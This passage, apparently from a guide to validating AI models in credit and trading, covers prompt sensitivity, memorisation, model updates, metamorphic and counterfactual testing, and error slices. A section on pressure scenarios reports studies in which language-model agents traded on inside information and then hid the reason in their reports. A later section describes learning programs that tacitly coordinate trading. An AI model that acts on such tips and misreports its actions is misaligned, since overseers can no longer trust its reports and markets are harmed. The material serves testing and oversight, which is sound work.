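4. The tester measures the distance between the two sets of shares, p and q, as D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Suppose the example lender uses a language model to judge applications. The model approves one applicant in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 75 of 100 after a harmless rewording. The distance is 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.05, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though a distance of 0.05 could easily be. If the applicant's true probability of default is 5%, the lender would expect to earn $270 on the loan, so refusing the applicant in a quarter of runs costs it an average of about $68 per application.

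Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on a borrower with an income of €60,000 and annual debt payments of €24,000. The prompt stated that debt payments between 30% and 50% of income meant medium risk, so the correct answer was "medium". They asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in five ways, 100 times each at three temperatures. With some wordings, the model often called the borrower high risk. Asking it to review the ratio did not fix this, and some attempts to clarify the task made the results worse. The lowest temperature they used was 0.8, so a lender that uses zero might see fewer errors.

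One wording asked for a classification followed by an explanation. Some replies gave "High risk" first and the correct rating, "Medium risk", a few lines later. A program that read only the first line would record the wrong rating, though a person reading the whole reply would see the right one. The lender therefore has to test the model together with the program that will read its answers.

The same method can show whether an irrelevant detail affects the decision. When Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked the model to name the best music album, it gave its most common answer 82% of the time at the highest temperature. That rose to 98% when the prompt described the user as a woman. A lender could add an applicant's sex or nationality to the prompt and see whether the share of approvals changes.

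### Consistency is not correctness

A perfectly repeatable model can still be useless for credit decisions. Han gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 32 real applications for credit secured on a home, from data released by the American credit-scoring company FICO. At temperature zero, the model produced identical text in all five runs of each application. But it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom a logistic regression had refused.

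Adding more agents produced a similar failure. Han left the temperature unset and passed the same applications through chains of agents, in which later agents read only the reports of earlier ones. The system gave its usual decision in 86% of runs with one agent and 62% with ten. The figure rose to 74% with 50 agents, but only because the system was treating nearly everyone alike, refusing 30 of the 32 applicants. A reviewer should therefore check how many applicants receive each decision as well as the repeatability score.

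Running a model several times and taking the majority decision reduces occasional errors but makes habitual ones more common. If the model judges a particular applicant correctly in 90% of runs, a majority of three will be correct 97% of the time. If it is wrong in 60% of runs, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. If the model always approves a certain kind of risky applicant, repeated runs will not reveal the mistake, so the lender has to compare the decisions with actual defaults.

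### When the model remembers the outcome

That comparison fails if the model's training text already includes the outcomes. A language model's training text ends at some date, called its knowledge cut-off. Suppose a trading firm tests a model with a 2025 cut-off on news from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. The model may predict that the bank's shares will fall because it can infer this from the news, or because its training text included many articles about the collapse. An out-of-time test does not solve this if the later period also ends before the cut-off.

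Song and colleagues describe a model's accuracy as a mixture:

accuracy = α × accuracy from memory + (1 − α) × accuracy from reasoning

The fraction of answers that come from memory, α, is unknown because a correct answer looks the same whether the model remembered or predicted it. Suppose a model remembers what happened to 20% of the stocks in a test and predicts the direction of the rest correctly 52% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.52, or about 62%, in the test, but will be 52% on new cases. If each trade gains or loses 1% and costs 0.05%, the average result falls from a profit of about 0.18% per trade in the test to a loss of 0.01% on new cases.

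*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall exact values of economic indicators from before their training cut-offs, but not from after them. Telling the models to use only information available at the time did not prevent this recall.

A language model is less likely to have memorised whether a particular person repaid a loan, since that information is rarely public. The risk of memorisation is greater for loans to large companies and for public datasets such as LendingClub's, which many researchers have analysed online. A model may also have learned that American mortgages made in 2007 did badly. If it raises every estimate of default because the input includes that date, it will appear to have predicted the crisis.

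### Measuring recall

The most direct test is to ask the model for an outcome, such as a company's closing share price on a given day, without supplying any evidence. If the model is accurate for dates before its training cut-off and inaccurate afterwards, it is remembering. Failing to recall the price doesn't rule out memory, because the model may still remember that the company did well.

Testers can also compare accuracy before and after a model's training cut-off, but must allow for changes in the market. Suppose a language model's accuracy falls from 61% to 52%, while a simple statistical model trained only on earlier prices falls from 55% to 53% over the same dates. The market may have become harder to predict by about two percentage points, which leaves about seven that memory could explain.

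A third test changes the facts, for example by replacing a profit warning with news of record profits, but keeps the company's name and the date. If the model still predicts the fall that actually happened, it is relying on memory more than on the text.

### Removing the effect of memory

The easiest remedy is to remove names and dates from the text. This often isn't enough, because other details can identify the company. Annual revenue of $383 billion, for example, points to Apple in 2023. Lopez-Lira and his co-authors found that models were very good at identifying hidden names from small clues. The tester can ask the model to name the company and then separately analyse the cases where it can't. Hiding the name also stops the model from using legitimate knowledge, such as what the company sells, so a drop in accuracy doesn't measure memory alone.

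Researchers can prevent a model from remembering the test period by training it only on text from before that period. He, Lv and colleagues did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). Their models used news to predict the next day's share prices and produced trading results comparable to those of a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that memory had contributed little to the larger model's results. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that memory contributed a lot for trading agents, whose high returns in backtests disappeared after their knowledge cut-offs.

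The difference may depend on the task. A model is unlikely to remember how thousands of shares moved on particular days, but an agent that trades a few famous companies over several months can benefit from remembering which ones did well. A firm can't assume that either result applies to its own strategy. Training a model with an early cut-off is also expensive, and a good result with that model doesn't show that the newer one the firm wants to use will work.

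The firm can instead test its chosen model only on events after the training cut-off. The published cut-off date may be unreliable, because providers sometimes continue training on newer text. A model that can search the web can also look up what happened. Data from after the cut-off are scarce too. Measuring an accuracy of around 50% to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 independent forecasts, which is more than nine years of trading days at one forecast a day. Forecasting 50 shares each day shortens the test, but by less than a factor of 50, because shares tend to move together.

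A live trial gives the cleanest evidence. In shadow running, the model makes forecasts on current cases, but its outputs are not used in decisions. The firm records each forecast before the outcome is known and subtracts realistic trading costs from the returns. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero, but a shorter trial can still expose a large failure. If the Sharpe ratio was 4 in the backtest and 0.5 in the first live year, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Running 20 trials and reporting only the best brings back the problem of backtest overfitting.

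### When the provider changes the model

A provider's update can change decisions even if the firm changes nothing. Han ran the 32 invented cases on four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same usual decisions as the first. Agreement then fell to 29 of the 32 cases (91%), and every change was towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so checking only those that changed in the third would have missed the new changes in the fourth.

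An average score can hide such changes. Han showed this with two logistic regressions, which have no randomness when they score an applicant. Both used the same five inputs, but the first was trained on 5,808 past applications and the second on 7,745. On 1,937 other applications, the AUC was 0.7901 for the first and 0.7899 for the second, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's score fell from 0.558 to 0.549, just below the refusal threshold of 0.55, which turned a refusal into a referral. The first model had scored all 23 applications within about 0.016 of a decision threshold, so a reviewer should include many borderline applications when comparing versions.

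A lender can keep a fixed set of past applications and run them several times on both the old and new versions of a model. Suppose two runs of the old version disagree on 1% of 1,000 applications, while the old and new versions disagree on 4%. Most of that 4% probably comes from the update, so the lender should examine each of the 40 changed decisions. If 30 are new approvals of applicants with a 15% chance of default, the update would cost the lender an expected $11,700 on those loans.

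What else needs retesting depends on the change:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model version | Accuracy, calibration, repeatability, wording, recall and any thresholds based on the old model's outputs |
| Provider removes or changes a sampling setting | Repeatability and the spread of answers |
| New prompt or a new program to read the answers | Decisions on the saved cases, and sensitivity to wording |
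| New tools, or a different arrangement of agents | Decisions, the routes to them, and the limits on the agent's actions |

The last row matters even if the language model stays the same. At temperature zero, Han's one-agent and ten-agent systems each repeated their own decisions perfectly but agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases.

A new version may also have a later knowledge cut-off. If the old model's training text ended in December 2024 and the new one's ends in December 2025, data from 2025 is a clean test only for the old model, and the firm has to start collecting clean results again.

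Han argues that these changes should trigger a new approval rather than wait for a scheduled review. He also recommends keeping the old model where possible, because a lender may have to explain a refusal months later. The new model would refer the same applicant, so its output can't be used to explain why the old one refused. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the lender can't rerun the decision, so it needs to have saved the prompt, settings, tool results and answer at the time of the decision.

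## Searching for surprising behaviour

A lender can compare a model's predictions with past defaults and check that its answers are repeatable, but these tests only show how the model behaves on the cases they include. The model may fail on cases nobody thought to include. To find such cases, testers write programs that try many inputs and flag those where the model breaks a rule.

The rules are expectations that the testers wrote down beforehand. They can be broad. Someone who writes that the order of an applicant's documents must not affect the decision doesn't have to guess which documents will cause trouble. But each expectation has to be precise enough for a program to check, and needs a point at which a violation counts as a surprise:

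| Change to the case | Expected effect | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by $2,000 and the debt-to-income ratio falls to match | Predicted risk does not rise | An approval becomes a refusal |
| Payslips and bank statements arrive in a different order | None | The usual decision over ten runs changes |
| The loan is for a sofa instead of a refrigerator | Predicted risk moves by less than one percentage point | The decision changes |
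| A trading agent receives prices and cash in cents instead of dollars | It orders the same number of shares | The order differs by more than 1% |

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes a case in a way that should have a known effect on the model's result. The tester runs a real application through the model, uses a program to make one change from the table, and runs the new version through the model as well. The program then compares the two results and flags the pair if the change did not have the expected effect.

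The tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant would have repaid, so the lender can run these tests on people it refused and on applications that arrived this morning. Neither group can be included in a comparison with actual defaults. For a scoring model trained with a monotonicity constraint on income, the first test in the table mostly checks that the constraint works, but a language model has no such guarantee.

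The largest study of metamorphic tests on language models found many violations, but many of them were false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) collected 191 testable relations from a review of 1,024 papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The models failed an average of 18% of roughly 560,000 tests, and up to 80% for some relations. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were genuine. If that share holds for all the violations, the true failure rate was about 11%. The models are old and the tasks were general, such as judging the sentiment of a text, so the rate for a current model that reads loan applications could be very different.

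False alarms occur when a change that looks harmless alters the meaning. Replacing "outstanding" with "excellent" preserves the meaning in an employer's reference, but not in a sentence about outstanding debts. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that the ambiguity of language makes these errors difficult to eliminate. A person therefore has to read the flagged cases.

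Some violations are also just chance, so the lender should rerun the original applications to see how many decisions change anyway.

Finding a violation doesn't reveal its cause. In ordinary software, a failed test can often be traced to a line of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* points out that the cause here may lie in billions of parameters. The lender may still be able to work around the problem. For example, it can have a program sort the documents into a fixed order before the model reads them, then test whether that order gives good decisions.

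### The smallest change that flips a decision

A counterfactual search starts with a decision and looks for the smallest realistic change to the input that would reverse it, whereas in a metamorphic test the tester chooses the change. Computer scientists developed many of the search methods to attack image classifiers, by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. Adding noise doesn't work for a loan application, because even a small amount could produce an impossible value, such as 1.3 telephones.

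Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, avoided this by using only values that occur in the training data. Their program is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and random variation:

1. It makes many copies of an application and replaces some of the values in each with values from other applicants.
2. It gives each copy a score, which is the change in the model's predicted probability, minus a penalty for the number of inputs changed and another for the size of the changes.
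3. It picks pairs of copies, favouring those with high scores, and mixes their values to make new copies.
4. It replaces a few more values at random, mostly in the inputs that have affected the prediction so far.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a copy gets the opposite decision. If it makes no progress, it reduces the penalties.

Hashemi and Fathi trained a model of ten decision trees on 600 German credit applications and ran the search on another 400. The search found changes that reversed the model's decision on all 400, altering an average of 2.35 of the 20 inputs. One applicant's predicted probability of default rose from 13% to 59% when the purpose of the loan changed from domestic appliances to a new car and the record of the applicant's property changed from savings or life insurance to unknown.

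Any model that uses its inputs will change its decision if they change enough, so reversing every decision does not necessarily reveal a fault. Some reversals are what a lender would want, such as the refusal that became an approval when a guarantor was added. A reversal is surprising only if it contradicts an expectation. In a separate run, Hashemi and Fathi let the program change only age, foreign-worker status and a field that combines sex with marital status, and it still reversed 105 of the 400 decisions. A lender that expected those inputs to make no difference would have 105 cases to investigate, and possibly a legal problem.

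The search also has to produce applicants who could exist. Hashemi and Fathi trained a second model to tell real applications from invented ones. It mistook 12% of the invented applications for real ones when the program chose each new value independently, and 49% when the program drew values from applicants who were similar in other respects.

A lender may not need a genetic algorithm to check small changes. If a model has 20 inputs with five possible values each, one application has 80 possible single changes and 3,040 possible double changes. A computer can score all of them quickly, and if none reverses the decision, the lender knows that no change of one or two inputs will. The computer can't score every combination of inputs, because there are about 95 trillion. A genetic algorithm tries only a tiny fraction of those, so a reversal may exist even if the algorithm doesn't find one.

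Newer searches look for stranger behaviour than a simple reversal. For example, Chandra and colleagues search tree models for glitches, where a prediction jumps and then jumps back. Almost nobody would write a specific test for that behaviour.

The most costly reversals may involve fields that the lender doesn't verify. Suppose an applicant's predicted probability of default falls from 20% to 6% when the stated purpose of the loan changes from "debt consolidation" to "home improvement". If the applicant's true risk is still 20%, the lender loses an expected $720 by approving the loan. Once brokers notice, they will tell their clients to state that purpose, and such reversals will no longer be rare. The lender should therefore run the search separately on the fields that applicants can change freely.

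### Groups with unusually high errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of cases on which the model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a search program that takes a trained model and cases with known outcomes, and returns rules that define groups. Each group's average error must exceed the overall average by a set amount, and the group should be coherent enough for a person to understand. As in other tests, the cases must not come from the training data.

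The risk of chance findings grows with the number of groups checked, and a program can check thousands. Suppose the example lender has 5,000 test loans and 20 inputs, and divides each input into five equal bands. Each pair of inputs, such as age and income, defines 25 slices of about 200 loans each. There are 190 pairs, so the program checks 4,750 slices. Suppose also that nothing is wrong with the model and every slice has a true default rate of 5%.

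A slice of 200 loans loses money if 19 or more borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the probability of this is about 0.58%. The program will therefore report about 28 loss-making slices, all of them due to chance. A reviewer could probably think of a convincing explanation for each one.

The lender can remove most of these by checking the 28 slices on another 5,000 loans. Each again has a 0.58% chance of appearing to lose money, so most likely none will. A slice with a true default rate of 15% would appear to lose money in both samples about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 10%, which loses only a little money, about 40% of the time. The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of how bad a slice is, because the program picked the slice for looking bad in the first sample.

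If the lender has too few loans for two samples, it can set a stricter standard of evidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% error rate by the number of slices. With 4,750 slices, the lender would need to see at least 26 defaults in a slice of 200 loans, and would miss a slice with a true default rate of 10% about nine times in ten. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict, ranks the slices from strongest to weakest evidence and limits the expected share of false alarms among those it reports.

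Another method, alpha-investing, treats the tolerated error rate as a budget. Each test uses up some of it, and each discovery adds some back. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) favours this method because its search program tests the most promising slices early, and the other two corrections don't use that order.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured both false alarms and missed problems. Their procedure shuffles the labels that say which cases belong to a group, to see how large a difference in error rates can arise by chance. It then checks any group that stands out on a second sample. They ran it on three sets of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, then used simulations with the same sample sizes to measure how reliable it was:

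| Question set | Groups tested | Questions in first and second samples | At least one false group after first sample | After second sample | Chance of confirming a real 15-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding codes in linked tables | 10 | 80 and 80 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 75 and 75 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 55 and 60 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 3.8% |

The second sample cut the false alarms by more than half, but the procedure almost always missed real gaps of 15 percentage points. A gap had to be about 36 points in the first two sets, and 46 in the third, to be detected 80% of the time. The procedure did find one very large gap, with the model failing 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. It confirmed no gaps on the two public question sets, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, but Repantis and colleagues say this can't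 rule out moderate differences. Their shuffling method also had no clear advantage over the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which selected the same groups on the real questions and raised fewer false alarms in the simulations.

Lenders usually have far more than 160 cases, but defaults are rare and slices can be small. When a search finds no bad slices, the report should therefore state how large a problem would have to be for the search to detect it.

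### Cases that look unfamiliar inside the network

A neural network turns each case into a long list of internal values, called activations, before it gives an answer. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed using these values to find cases that look unfamiliar to the network. Their "surprise" is a measure of novelty, whether or not the output contradicts an expectation. One version estimates how common the activations are:

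LSA(x) = −log[ (1/n) × Σᵢ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)) ]

Here a(x) is the list of activations for the new case, a(xᵢ) is the list for training case i, and n is the number of training cases. K is a bell-shaped function that is large when two lists are close together. A case with few close neighbours has a low average and so a high surprise score.

The other version works for models that sort cases into classes, such as "repays" and "defaults":

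DSA(x) = distance from x to its nearest training case in the same class / distance from that training case to the nearest one in another class

If the new applicant is 3 units from the nearest training case in the class the network predicts, and that training case is 2 units from the other class, the score is 1.5. If the applicant were half a unit away, the score would be 0.25.

To find out whether such scores help to find errors, researchers sort test cases by score and see how early the errors appear. The usual measure, the average percentage of faults detected, is

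APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions) / (N × M) + 1/(2N)

where N is the number of cases and M the number of errors. If ten cases contain two errors, in positions 1 and 3, the result is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 85%. A random order gives about 50%.

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared surprise scores with the simplest alternative, which is to put the cases where the network is least confident first. They trained 100 networks for each task. On ordinary test data, the results were:

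| Task | Distance-based surprise | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| Images of clothing | 76.7% | 86.4% |
| Small colour photographs | 61.2% | 70.8% |
| Film reviews | 66.2% | 73.5% |

Surprise was better than chance but worse than confidence on every task. It also took almost 18 minutes to sort the digits, compared with about a second for confidence.

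*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that distance-based surprise scored between 49% and 51% on ordinary data from five tasks, while confidence scored between 77% and 89%. But the paper used surprise as a coverage measure, selecting cases to represent every level of surprise instead of putting the most surprising first. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether surprising cases contain more errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) had already found that coverage measures, including those based on surprise, rarely correlate with the number of faults found.

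Novelty may still be a useful addition to confidence. Li and colleagues' method, which combines measures of how unusual a case is and how close it is to another class, ranked first in 14 of 18 comparisons. Confidence did poorly when half the cases came from deliberate attacks, falling to around 50% on three of the four image tasks. This result is relevant to lenders worried about fraudulent applications.

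All of these experiments used images or text and counted every error equally. For a lender, the worst errors are predictions that are confident but wrongly low in risk, and reviewing the least confident predictions first leaves those cases until last. A lender could sensibly review some applications near the approval line, some unfamiliar ones, and some for which a simpler model gives a different result, then see which group contains the costliest mistakes.

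### Putting an agent under pressure

An agent's failures may depend on the whole situation it is in, so testers simulate one. In a pressure scenario, the agent gets a job, simulated tools and messages from invented colleagues that give it a reason to break a rule. The tester records what the agent does and how it reports its actions, then checks the report against the log.

In the best-known example, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn gave GPT-4 a simulated portfolio to manage and a tip based on inside information. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 acted on the tip more often than not, without being told to and despite a warning that management would be unhappy to discover that it had traded on inside information. When questioned, it gave a false justification more than 80% of the time, although nobody had told it to lie.

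GPT-4 is long out of date, but in *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario on seven newer models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The agent received a public recommendation to hold its shares and a private tip about a merger, so it had little reason to buy other than the tip. The researchers varied the pressure on the agent and its standing instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless, and ran each combination 100 times. They also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, one proposed a strategy and one made the decision.

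| Result | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in its report, if it had traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked directly, if the report was false | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Once an agent had traded, it nearly always hid the reason, so single agents and teams differed mainly in how often they traded. They differed most when the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions were ethical. In those conditions, teams traded and kept up the deception in 80% of runs, compared with about 9% for single agents. A bank that tested each agent alone would have greatly underestimated the risk.

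Teamwork may not explain the whole gap. The first agent in each team had the job of passing on relevant public and private signals, which could have made the tip seem more acceptable to the others. The seven models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and another language model judged whether each report was deceptive. The 100 runs per combination measure behaviour in that one scenario quite precisely, but give little evidence of how the same agent would respond in a different one, such as a supplier offering a bribe.

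Finding the problem helped to reduce it. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, with none about insider trading, and the rate of sustained deception by teams fell from 62% to 30%. Further training, in which a smaller honest model guided the larger one, reduced the rate to 15%, which is still far too high for a trading desk.

A firm that builds its own scenario should also run it without the tip. If the agent buys the shares just as often, the tip is not the cause. The firm should also compare the agent's explanation with a separate log, which might show that the agent read a message about a merger just before a purchase it attributed to "market analysis". Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in real use, so good behaviour in a scenario is weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

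### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Some failures appear only when several programs interact. A simulated market can reveal them because the programs trade with one another and their orders move the price. Backtests miss these failures because they use recorded prices, which don't react to new orders.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) uses a simulated market to study programs that learn by trial and error. In the underlying economic model, a few informed traders know something about what an asset is worth, while others trade for unrelated reasons. If the informed traders buy heavily, the price rises and reveals what they know. They would earn more if they all bought less, but each one gains by buying slightly more than the rest. Competition should therefore push their profits down.

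The researchers replaced the informed traders with learning programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, identifies the method as Q-learning. Such a program keeps an estimate, Q, of how profitable each action is, and updates it after every trade. In its simplest form, ignoring later profits, the update is

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

where r is the latest profit and α sets how fast the program learns. The programs ended up trading cautiously and earning more than competition would allow. They had no agreement and no way to communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

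Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms, one of which is a price trigger. The programs hold back as long as the price looks normal, but trade aggressively for a while if it moves as though one of them had stopped holding back. The threat of lower profits makes holding back worthwhile. This happens when there is little random trading, so that each program can tell from the price what the others are doing, and when many investors pay little attention to information about the asset's value.

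In other conditions, the cause is a bias in how the programs learn. Suppose cautious trading earns 1.0 on average, aggressive trading earns 1.2, and a program has estimated both correctly. It then makes an aggressive trade and, through bad luck, loses 5. With a learning rate α of 0.1, its estimate for aggressive trading falls to 1.2 + 0.1 × (−5 − 1.2), or 0.58. The program now prefers cautious trading, so it rarely tries aggressive trading again and doesn't correct its estimate. Good luck doesn't have this lasting effect, because a program that overestimates an action keeps choosing it and soon corrects the estimate. If every program learns this way, they all become cautious.

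Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, arguing that the word means a secret agreement and that the Wharton paper itself says there was none. The objection matters for the law, and *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes both the legality of such behaviour and the liability for it as controversial. It matters less to a firm that wants to know what its programs will do, because the higher profits come from other investors whatever the behaviour is called.

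Realism is a harder problem. The programs play the same game repeatedly, and the researchers examine them once their learning has settled. In a real market, conditions may change long before then. Firms also retrain and replace their programs, competitors use different methods, and few firms would let a program learn by losing real money. In an earlier description of the work, Dou and colleagues call their set-up a "theoretical laboratory". Their results show that programs can learn to hold back without being instructed to, but not that they do so in real markets.

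A trading firm can use the same kind of simulation to examine its own programs. It runs several copies together and calculates

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (fully coordinated profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the programs act as one. With profits of 125, where competition would give 100 and full coordination 140, the result is about 0.63. The firm can then force one copy to trade aggressively for a single round. If the others respond aggressively and later return to caution, this suggests a price trigger. If they barely react, biased learning is more likely, and making the programs retry rejected actions more often may help.

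### What an empty search shows

Eventually the searches stop finding anything new. How much this shows depends on how the testers chose the cases. If they drew the cases at random from those the model will handle, they can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. The method takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

probability that the next case shows a new type of failure ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of cases tested

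Suppose the example lender tests 20,000 randomly chosen applications and sorts the failures into types. If 12 types appear exactly once, the estimated chance that a new application shows a new type of failure is 12/20,000, or 0.06%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 20,000 cases at random. It shows a type of failure absent from the rest only if it is one of the 12 cases whose type appeared once. A new application drawn in the same way is in almost the same position as the removed case.

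At that rate, a lender with 50,000 applications a year should expect the model to fail on about 30 of them in ways its testers have never seen. Because the estimate is based on only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.1%. The estimate excludes repeats of known failures, which may be far more common, and doesn't measure how much damage a new failure would do.

The estimate also depends on how the reviewer sorts the failures. If the 12 failures belong to six types that each appeared twice, the estimate drops to zero, so the lender should decide how to sort failures before counting them. New types may remain even when the estimate is zero. If the 20,000 applications had produced no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.015% by the rule of three.

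None of this works for a targeted search. A program such as PermuteAttack deliberately creates unusual applications, so the share that fail can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary applications that will. If a targeted search finds nothing, either the model has few faults or the search is bad at finding them.

The lender can measure how well the search works by planting faults in a copy of the loan model. It might plant 20, such as one that cuts the predicted risk by five percentage points for everyone who works for one employer. If the search finds 16 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of similar faults. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, because people tend to plant the kinds of fault that are already known.

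The Good–Turing estimate is also valid only if future applications resemble the ones tested. If the lender starts accepting applications through a price-comparison website, it may attract people with different incomes, debts and reasons for borrowing. The 0.06% would not apply to them, and the lender would need a new random sample of applications from that website.

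## Comparing the full model with simplified versions of itself

Another way to find cases worth examining is to make a simpler version of the full model (the one proposed for use, with all its inputs), run both on the same applications and look at those where the decisions differ. The comparison also shows how much the lender gains from the full model's complexity. The lender needs to know this because a complex model is harder to test and explain.

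### Ways to simplify a model

The most direct way to simplify a model is to drop some inputs and retrain it, which researchers call ablation. Comparing the retrained model with the full one measures what the dropped inputs add beyond those that remain. If the example loan model uses both monthly and annual income, the lender can drop either one without hurting performance, even though the model relies heavily on income, so the lender should also try dropping related inputs together.

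The lender can also forbid interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Any scoring model's output can be split into parts:

output = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here f₀ is a constant, each fⱼ depends on a single input, each fⱼₖ depends on a pair of inputs, and the dots stand for terms with three or more. Credit models usually add up these terms as log-odds, but percentages are easier to follow. Suppose a model has only two inputs, which divide applicants into four equally common groups with these predicted probabilities of default:

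| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 3% | 10% |
| High income | 2% | 3% |

1. The constant is the average of the four, 4.5%.
2. Low earners average 6.5%, so the single-input term for income is +2 points for them and −2 for high earners. Debt works the same way, with +2 for high debt and −2 for low debt.
3. The pair term is whatever remains. For low earners with high debt, the constant and the single-input terms add up to 8.5%, so the pair term is +1.5 points.

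A version without interactions would predict 8.5% for that group and approve it, but the full model predicts 10% and refuses it. If the full model is right, each of those approvals loses an expected $60.

The pair term is also +1.5 points for high earners with low debt, the safest group in the table, because the other terms alone would put their risk too low, at 0.5%. So a reviewer can't interpret a pair term by itself. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) found a pair term in a model of LendingClub loans that seemed to make high earners with small loans riskier than low earners with large ones, which they considered contrary to basic financial reasoning. But the single-input terms for income and loan amount had the opposite effect, so the pair term alone doesn't show that the model rated those high earners as riskier overall.

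The model was an explainable boosting machine, which has this additive form from the start. The software fits a small tree to one input at a time, cycling through the inputs for up to 10,000 rounds. It then combines each input's trees into a single curve that a reviewer can plot. The developer can also allow a few terms for pairs of inputs. In the LendingClub data, adding nine pair terms improved the F1 score, which balances missed defaults against false alarms, by at most 0.4%. Using more than ten of the 87 inputs also brought no substantial improvement.

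Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Sudjianto and Zhang mention a way to rewrite a boosted-tree model as a linear model with one input per leaf, which is 1 if the applicant ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. The developer can then delete leaves that barely affect the predictions.

A surrogate learns from the full model's outputs instead of from repayment outcomes. To make a surrogate tree, the lender takes three steps:

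1. It runs the full model on many applications and records the predicted probabilities.
2. It trains a small tree, perhaps with eight leaves, to predict those probabilities from the same inputs.
3. It compares the tree with the full model on applications that it held back.

Training a simplified model to match the full model's predicted probabilities requires no repayment records, so the lender can include people it refused. This procedure is called distillation when the lender intends to use the smaller model in place of the full one. The probabilities can be more informative training data than repayment outcomes, because two borrowers who both repaid may have had very different risks of default.

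To simplify an agent, the lender can remove a tool or substitute a smaller language model. If an agent that checks invoices makes the same decisions without web search, the lender can remove the search tool so that the agent can't follow instructions hidden in a web page. The lender has to run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation between runs.

A challenger is a model built separately, often by different people using different data. When it disagrees with the full model, any of those differences could be the cause. The advantage of a challenger is that it doesn't inherit the full model's mistakes. If the lender's records wrongly show some defaults as repaid, simplified versions trained on them will learn the same error, but a challenger trained on a credit bureau's records may not.

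| Comparison | What a difference measures |
|---|---|
| Fewer inputs | What the dropped inputs add beyond the rest |
| No interactions | What combinations of inputs add |
| Pruned model | What the deleted detail adds |
| Surrogate or distilled model | How much of the full model's behaviour a simpler form cannot express |
| Agent without a tool | What the tool contributes |
| Agent with a smaller language model | What the larger one contributes |
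| Challenger | The combined effect of different data, inputs and methods |

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the share of applicants for whom two models make the same decision. A high rate can be misleading when the full model makes the same decision for most applicants. If it approves 95% of them, a rule that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time, without using any information about the applicants. The lender can detect this by calculating agreement separately for the applicants the full model refuses, where the rule agrees 0% of the time.

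Fidelity is how closely a simplified version reproduces the full model's outputs. For probabilities, the usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the full model's prediction for applicant i, gᵢ is the simplified version's, and f̄ is the full model's average prediction. A version that predicts this average for everyone has an R² of zero, so it can't score well the way the approve-everyone rule did. But a version with a high R² can still change some decisions. If the full model's predictions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of √0.05 × 10, or about 2.2 points, which is enough to move an applicant from 8% to 10%, across the approval line.

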